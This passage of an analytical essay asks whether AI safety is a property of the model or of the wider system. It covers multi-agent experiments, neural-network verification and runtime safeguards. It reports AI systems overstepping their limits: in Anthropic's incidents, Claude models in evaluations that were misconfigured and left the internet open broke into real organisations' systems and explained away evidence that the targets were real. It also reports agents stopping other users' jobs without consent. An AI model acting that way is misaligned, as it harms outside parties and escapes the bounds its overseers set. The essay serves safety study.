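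A system-level view of safety still includes the model. Dobbe describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. US accident investigators faulted the car's design for letting drivers disengage for long periods. They also found that the automated system could not identify the truck. Either better driver supervision or better vision might have prevented the death, so the case supports work on both.

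Dobbe also concedes that expecting these methods to transfer easily would be naive. AI systems are so flexible that it is hard to write down the constraints they should obey, and a hazard analysis is hard to do if nobody can say what the system is for.

### The phishing email

Dobbe writes mostly about accidents and unintended harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a related argument about deliberate misuse. An attacker might send someone a phishing email that mentions a close project deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text contains nothing malicious, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. Developers could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

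The same argument applies to other kinds of misuse. Whether an output is harmful depends on context that an attacker can leave out of the request. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concern ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing later. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mostly outside the model, at the places where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work regardless of who or what wrote the email.

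They grant some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse requests for them. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same group. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and that aligning models and testing them for dangerous behaviour are not useless.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented, so these images are actually an example of missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, but added that many developers refuse all requests for nude images and that this trade-off is worthwhile. So a rule inside the model can be a good idea even when the model cannot tell harmful requests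 from harmless ones. Whether it is depends on how much is lost by refusing both, which is little for nude images and a great deal for emails.

Cullen O'Keefe makes a similar point in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask whether anyone can certify a model as safe without knowing its use, while O'Keefe asks where to put the safety work. Someone who answers "no" to the first question can still put a good deal of that work into the model.

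A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* distinguishes a part's quality from the reasons for trusting it. If a metal rod meets a safety standard for cars, the standard gives the builder a reason to rely on it in a car. If the standard had never existed, the rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe, but fitting the rod would be foolish. On this reading, the whole-system argument is about the reasons for relying on a component, and it still allows that some components are better than others.

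The point about missing context also holds less widely than it did in 2024, when people mostly used language models to produce text one answer at a time. An agent that works for hours with files and websites has much more context. The point still holds for misuse, because an attacker can hide the purpose of a job by splitting it up, but it is a weaker excuse for accidents in which the agent had the relevant evidence.

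### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues describe two communities that use the word "safety" for different work. "Upstream" safety is what developers of general-purpose models do before anyone knows how the models will be used. Google DeepMind, for instance, has defined levels of capability in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research at which a model might become dangerous. "Downstream" safety is the older engineering practice of starting from a hazard in a known setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and working back to its causes.

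Model developers and the engineers who build systems around their models can judge the same failure rate differently. Attempts to bypass a model's safeguards sometimes succeed in tens of percent of cases, while a downstream engineer may need unsafe failures to occur less than once per million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that even this gap does not show that the model is unacceptable, because acceptability depends on what a successful attack lets the attacker do.

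Upstream work may also supply the best counterexample to the whole-system argument. Some developers want to argue that a model is unable to cause a particular unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If so, evidence about the model is enough to rule out that outcome, because it covers all of those settings. For example, a program that can only sort photographs cannot design a virus, wherever it is installed. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong such an argument can be for large models, whose workings nobody fully understands. It also gets harder to make as models improve. But the form of argument is legitimate, so the claim that nobody can establish safety from the component alone holds only when the component is capable of doing the harm.

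For capable models, McDermid and colleagues hope to combine the two kinds of work. Upstream researchers would identify general ways in which models go wrong, and downstream engineers would work out what each would mean in their application. For example, if a self-driving car's model learned from French roads and now has to drive in Germany, "the data have shifted" is too vague for engineers to act on. They need to know whether the same signs mean the same thing in both countries, and whether they are the same size, since smaller signs are harder to detect from a distance. Similarly, if the hospital received a report that its model is weak on rare combinations of drug and disease, it could count how many of its patients have them. McDermid and colleagues call this translation a research problem, and it would need far more detail about failures than most developers' safety frameworks require.

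### Safe alone, less safe in a team

If a model's behaviour on its own predicted its behaviour in a larger system, the dispute would matter little in practice. Researchers can test this prediction in experiments with teams of agents by keeping the model the same and changing only how the agents are arranged.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who could not message one another. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients,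 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Staying within it meant missing at least half the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

With all five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender when the most popular articles were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. On a third, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most of the others had smaller ones. A good result for a single agent therefore did not predict how a team of the same agents would do, nor did a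 team's good result on one task predict its result on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody looks after the whole because everybody is doing their own part. Leveson found the same problem among human engineers. After a Titan rocket left a satellite in the wrong orbit in 1999, investigators could not identify anyone in charge of the whole software process.

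To measure the effect, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to determine from each sepsis run's record whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then compared each arrangement with the plain team, first directly and then after adjusting statistically for those three behaviours. If the behaviours explain an arrangement's advantage, the adjustment should remove most of it.

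| Arrangement | Advantage over the plain team in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Advantage left after adjusting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage but almost none of the benefit of the safety document, a written statement of the system's safety goals. The document apparently works by making each programmer more cautious.

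The 84% figure warrants some caution. The labelling model knew each run's final result before it read the record. It had to quote evidence for every label, but knowing the result could still have nudged the labels toward agreement with it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The goals also conflicted by design, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between patients and money, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one.

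Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to combine the safety document with a lead who could change any part of the program. In nearly every case, this brought the teams close to the single agent's level or above it, without changing the model.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user has an agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the coordinator. Many agents never acted, and as teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell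 from 66% to 10%.

In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams succeeded in 93% and the coordinator in 97%. The model was the same in both conditions, so testing the model alone could not have predicted these success rates.

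In another setting, agents placed group orders, and one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of the runs, that agent ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with the checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. A simple rule in the ordering software fixed many of the failures that looked like carelessness in the agents.

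These experiments measure how well a group is served more than how much harm it suffers. Having everyone's requests in one place also gave the coordinator a large advantage. Teams can still do better than a coordinator. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

Paliskara and colleagues also found large differences between models in the same arrangement, which is evidence that the model matters too. In the computing task, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there was consent, and nobody compared its judgments with a human's.

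Problems sometimes arise because the agents are the same. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), every agent in a group saw the same record of an earlier success, and in all 24 runs they all chose the same option. That choice may be sensible for one agent, but it wastes capacity when every agent makes it.

### Four incidents and one open connection

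Four incidents at Anthropic help show how much depended on the model and how much on its surroundings. Anthropic tests Claude models on hacking exercises in which they must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It told the models that the exercises were simulations without internet access. But one outside partner's test environments were misconfigured and left the internet open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs of four models, namely Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5's harmful software ran on 15 outside systems.

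Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they assumed they had no internet access. None of the prompts had listed which systems were in bounds.

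In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added the fourth incident and revised this judgment. The company wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

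Some of the evidence came from replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the recorded run, changed what it saw, and watched what it did next. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the history of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the clues were apparently readable and Mythos 5 had explained them away.

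Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. The model was the same throughout, so a line or two of added text accounted for the drop.

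Anthropic also compared models in roughly the same situation, a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. They might have held back in a real one, but Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation during the real incident, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers limited reassurance.

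Anthropic's July and September accounts are compatible. By the company's estimate, none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents also would have caused little or no harm if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that the targets were real. *Engineering a Safer World* warns that picking one event as the "root cause" is arbitrary, and that people often pick one that is convenient or that they know how to fix. After a DC-10's cargo door opened in flight in 1972, the manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed it and rejected the design changes that investigators recommended. If Anthropic had kept to its July account, it would have had good reason to repair its test environments but less reason to investigate the model.

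The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to separate the model's safety from the system's. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that the task was now impossible, and rightly tried to abandon it, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, but between those attempts it also did the wrong thing, looking for other targets and breaking into a real one.

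Isolation also doesn't help when testers intentionally connect a model to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had given it access. Anthropic says that secure infrastructure is one of several layers of defence, and that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Some of the monitors the company tested afterwards would have caught all three of the incidents reported in July, while others would have missed one. All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

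### How the two kinds of failure combine

A rough calculation shows how the amount of harm depends on both the model and the system around it. Suppose a company runs 100,000 such exercises a year and accidentally leaves one in 1,000 connected to the internet, which makes 100 connected runs. If the model does serious harm in 82% of connected runs, the company can expect 82 harmful runs a year. With a model that does serious harm in 31% of them, it can expect 31. If it keeps the worse model but leaves only one exercise in 10,000 connected, it can expect about 8.

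The percentages come from a simulation designed to provoke harmful behavior, so they are not a sound basis for predicting real incidents. But the number of harmful runs depends on the product of two rates: how often somebody misconfigures a network and how often the model then acts harmfully. Tests of the model estimate only the second, and the replays of Opus 4.7 suggest that even this rate can change completely with a notice on the target system. For a model capable of serious harm, the whole-system argument therefore proves that testing the model is not enough.

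The model's behaviour still matters, because halving its rate of serious harm halves the number of harmful runs, however careful the company is with its networks. Safety also depends more on the model as people give agents more access. An agent that needs the internet for its job is connected in every run, so a 1% rate of serious harm over 100,000 runs would mean 1,000 harmful runs unless some other check stopped them.

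## What a formal proof covers and what it leaves out

An agent that runs 100,000 times a year needs a failure rate lower than most testing can demonstrate. A formal proof doesn't depend on a sample of tests, because it covers a whole set of inputs at once. The usual statement about a neural network f has the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P

where X is a set of inputs and P is a property of the output. Suppose a small network suggests a dose from a child's weight and kidney function. X could contain every weight from 10 to 40 kilograms together with every level of kidney function below some threshold, and P could be "the dose is at most 200 milligrams". A proof would rule out a larger dose in all of these cases. It would not cover a child who weighs 41 kilograms, and it would not show that 200 milligrams is the right limit.

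### A proof about a very small network

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Here is a network with two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the claim to prove is that y never exceeds 0.5.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the range of each quantity. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does the second ReLU. These ranges allow a difference of at most 1 − 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim, because the method does not account for the connection between the two ReLUs. The first reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and there the second is also 1.

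Linear bound propagation keeps some of that connection. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The second ReLU simply equals x₁ + x₂, which is never negative. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≤ 0.5

This just proves the claim, but it would not prove that y is at most 0.4.

Case splitting gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most 0. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first ReLU is zero and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 0. So y never exceeds 0 in the square, and no smaller upper bound is possible because y = 0 when both inputs are 0.

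The interval method is sound, meaning it never proves a false bound, but incomplete, meaning it fails to prove some true ones. A regulator who rejected every network the method could not prove safe would reject some safe ones. Splitting on every ReLU makes the method complete for networks like this one, but each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore compute bounds first and split only where the bounds are too weak, a strategy called branch and bound.

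A tool can also split the input region into smaller boxes and check each one. Cutting the square into four smaller squares is enough for plain intervals to prove that y is at most 0.5. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, which is manageable, but 2^3,072 boxes for a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers, which is far too many to check.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

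In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied a tool called Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and an early target for such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the system as 45 small networks that issue turn advisories. Each network takes five numbers about the state of the aircraft and has 300 neurons in six layers. Four properties are checked on every network and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The 2017 runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

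In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. The property was false in 47 of the 186 cases, and for each of these the tools found an input that violated it.

The competition has been held every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results varied a good deal by task.

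| Task | Adjustable values in each network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising objects from a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
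| Classifying small pictures (vision transformers) | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use, but they relied on the 2023 competition, and tools have improved since. The winning tool now easily handles the largest network in the table, although some of the questions about that network allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers in the table are about 2,000 times smaller, and their designers had already cut the number of layers to make verification feasible, yet 77 questions about them were left open. Language models belong to the same family of designs and have billions of adjustable values, so these results give little reason to expect a proof about a whole language model soon.

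No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, at least partly because most of the properties were false. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A formal property can only use terms that have a mathematical definition. Properties of ACAS Xu are easier to define because its inputs are already quantities such as speeds and distances. A driving network receives the brightness of each pixel, and nobody has a formula that holds for exactly those images in which a pedestrian is ahead. If such a formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network. The National Academies point out the same difficulty with defining what it means for an image to contain a car.

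Verification researchers usually prove a property called local robustness. They take one picture that the network classifies correctly and prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. The property is precise, but it relies on a person's label for what the original picture shows. The proof does not cover a pedestrian in a different picture.

One way around this is to put a second network in front of the one being checked. In one competition task, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network being checked estimates the distance from the picture. "The estimate is close to the chosen distance" is then a formal property of the two networks joined together. α,β-CROWN proved it in 8 of 21 cases and found a counterexample in 12. The generator draws each picture from the distance and four other numbers, at a resolution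 of 64 by 64 pixels or less. A proof covers only the pictures it can draw, which may not include a vehicle at dusk, for example.

Engineers can also state the property for the whole car, for example that it never touches a pedestrian. Such a property is often easier to formalise than correct perception, but proving it requires a mathematical description of pedestrians, sensors and brakes.

### Small sets of inputs

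Each of these proofs covers a huge number of inputs that differ only slightly. The vision-transformer task allows each of 3,072 colour values to move by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. That permits about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different pictures, far more than anyone could test, but they would all look the same to a person. The moving-camera task covers movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, so a robot that drives over a pebble would move its camera outside the range the proof covers.

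A property is harder to prove for a larger set of inputs, and it is also more likely to be false. Kaulen entered some of the best image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. When each colour value may change by 2 steps out of 255, one of them labels 83.5% of the test pictures correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. With a change of 8 steps, the corresponding network gets 57.2% right and is provably robust on only 35.5%, so the wider guarantee comes with more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

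Real changes such as rain, a dirty lens or a new kind of vehicle also differ in shape from these sets. The National Academies note that simple changes to an image often cannot describe a shift in the weather. They suggest learning the shift with a generative model and verifying against that model. A competition task does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side, and six tools settled all 72 of its questions. The approach seems promising, but its guarantees again depend on how well the generative model captures the shift.

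A similar problem arises with text. In the chatbot task, researchers reword a sentence in several ways, use a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. They then check whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated, and it may contain points that correspond to no sentence. Some of the 662 counterexamples could be points of this second kind, which would make them harmless. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

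### The model of the world inside the proof

A proof about a system's outputs does not by itself establish what happens when people act on them. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the system's advice, but whether aircraft collide also depends on what the pilots do with it. To prove something about collisions, engineers must add equations for how the aircraft move, and the proof then holds only for aircraft that move as those equations describe.

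The designers of the drone task wanted to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. The physics of flight involves functions that many verifiers handle badly, so they trained a small neural network to approximate the physics and used that instead. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs. Those proofs are correct for a drone that moves as the network predicts. Somebody has to show separately that real drones move that way.

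*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for how accurate such a model must be. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the property should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so for the formula to give 99% confidence over one hour, ε must be below about 1 in 3.6 million. By the rule of 3/n from testing, showing such a low ε takes about 11 million steps without a model error, or 300 hours of driving, on roads that resemble those where people will use the car. The formula is pessimistic because many errors in a model are harmless. Even so, a proof about the physical world doesn't eliminate the need for testing, though part of that testing is now of the model's equations instead of the car.

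### The code and the arithmetic that run the network

Most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. The order of additions therefore matters. For example, (−16,777,216 + 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1, while −16,777,216 + (16,777,216 + 1) gives 0. Two computers can add the same terms in different orders and get different outputs from the same network.

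The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a network only barely satisfies or violates a property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could count both as correct. For 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to meet the input limits exactly and specified which software runs the network. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other software.

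One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the idealised mathematics. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code to test tools that attempt this. They range from a single activation function to whole networks, and each comes with a known correct answer. Hardware can still undermine a verified program. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through physical properties of the chips.

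Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of the 1,135 such verdicts came from one unfinished tool that wrote out its counterexamples incorrectly, but the winner also gave one.

Mistaken proofs are harder to catch than mistaken counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network on them. On the vision transformer task, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT got full marks because nobody had a counterexample. Its proofs may all be correct, but the task's designers had removed most pictures for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the task may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts on other tasks.

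The solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition's organisers hope to require written proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Despite these gaps, Dalrymple and colleagues propose basing the safety of powerful AI on proofs and similar guarantees. They start from the limits of testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

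A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain that description is.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. This may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

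The world model lets engineers write specifications about outcomes. Checking that no draft order exceeds the dose ceiling requires only the text of the order, but checking that no order harms a patient requires a model of what drugs do to people. The proposal accepts either kind of specification, and the AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

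Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part. For the world model, the ranking runs from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. For the specification, it runs up to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Their examples vary widely in difficulty. One near-term goal is translating a program from one language to another, which needs little more than a definition of when two programs behave alike. Another is DNA synthesisers that provably refuse to make certain pathogens. They also describe a medical diagnosis agent whose world model is a model of the human body, but no existing model of the body is nearly detailed enough to prove a diagnosis correct.

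### Objections to the proposal

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit.

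The first reply is sound, although an honest guarantee may then be too weak to be useful. The second is less convincing, because a proof of safety has to cover every course of action that could cause harm, while a dangerous plan needs good enough predictions for only one, and whoever carries it out can correct mistakes along the way. The third reply is right that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than hidden ones, but a road test in real rain does not require anyone to model rain in equations. Testing and proof can therefore fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both.

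People are especially hard to model. The proposal deals with this by listing the behaviours a person might show and requiring safety for all of them, without predicting which one will occur. This works if the list is neither too short nor too long. If pedestrians may do anything physically possible, one of them can step out a metre in front of any moving car, so only a parked car can be proven never to hit anyone. If the model assumes that pedestrians look before they cross, the car can drive, but the proof no longer covers children who don't look.

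Specifications are also hard to get right, because harm is vague and an easily measured substitute may stop tracking it once an AI tries hard to satisfy the substitute. A hospital that measured safety by the number of recorded allergic reactions could improve its figure by leaving some unrecorded. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because most sources of data fit several sets of preferences, even when the data are unlimited. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches also need some statement of what the AI should do. That is mostly true, but an error in the specification does more damage when people have been told that the system is guaranteed safe.

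Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, share part of the proposal's outlook but would prove less. They consider it impractical to verify large models directly, because the models are too large and lack specifications. They would instead have the model convert sensor data into an explicit list of objects and relations, and apply formal reasoning to the list. They acknowledge that noise and perception errors carry over into the list. If the model misses a cyclist, the car can still hit the cyclist even if every later step is provably correct.

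### What came of the programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped the gatekeeper would give the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, and it planned to try the gatekeeper on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

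ARIA changed the plan before spending any of this money on its original purpose. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, gives two reasons in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity.

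The change of plan is partly a success and partly a retreat. Cybersecurity suits formal methods because the proof is about a program or a chip design, which has a fairly exact specification. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. The new plan's later goals still include power grids, medical devices and systems with neural controllers. But the emphasis has moved from proving that an AI acts safely in the world to proving that the things AI produces are correct. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. ARIA changed the plan because of the pace of AI and the politics, so the change does not show that a gatekeeper is impossible.

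### Whether AI-written proofs remove the difficulty

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2024, even simple guarantees about software required a lot of specialised work. They expected AI to take over much of it, and by 2026 that was happening. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, is one sign. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong verdicts from it.

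Proofs are also unusually safe to ask an AI for, because if a small, trusted program checks every step, it doesn't matter whether the AI that found the proof is honest or reliable. A checker can be a few hundred lines long, so people can read it.

But better proof-writing does not help when the statement is false. Many of the statements in the competition were false, even though people had chosen them as reasonable requirements for a network. A claim such as "this language model never drafts an overdose" is probably false of every current model, so even a perfect prover could only find a draft that refutes it. This is a reason to prove properties of a simple gate around the model, or of a program the model wrote, rather than of the model itself.

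The size of the statement is also an obstacle. The claim about the example network above fits on one line, but larger networks can contain tens of millions of numbers. Today's proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write proofs for a computer to check, were not designed for objects that large. In slides for a talk, Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in a general proof assistant such as Lean can crash the program. Better engineering could well solve this, and ARIA is funding some of that work.

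Specifications are likely to remain difficult to write for longer than proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. It supplies 12,504 formal specifications to start from, but a hospital has no such collection. Ammann writes that when proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people still have to review those. In the Warsaw accident, the landing software blocked the thrust reversers as its specification required, so a perfect proof would have shown that the software was correct.

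Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also using AI to propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. Suppose one rule limits each dose of a painkiller to 1,000 milligrams and another limits the daily total to 4,000. An AI could quickly point out that six 1,000-milligram doses in a day satisfy the first rule but break the second, and a pharmacist would see that the first rule is not enough. Such help could make specifications much better, but it depends on someone who knows what the rule is for, and it does not reveal facts missing from the model of the patient.

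## External checks that stand between a model and its actions

If a large model is too hard to prove safe, engineers can put a short, proven program between it and whatever it controls. Hospitals use a similar safeguard for patients who give themselves morphine after major surgery by pressing a button on a pump. Nobody can verify that a patient in pain will press the button sensibly, and too much morphine can kill, so the pump stops responding once the patient has had the maximum dose.

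*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) includes the morphine pump among its examples. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had published the Simplex architecture, a general design for such cases, in 2001.

### How Simplex works

Sha introduces the idea with an example in which one program sorts lists quickly but is too complicated to verify, while the slower bubble sort has been proven correct. A small verified object stands between the fast program and the list. It lets the program rearrange items but not add, delete or change them, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter how the fast program works.

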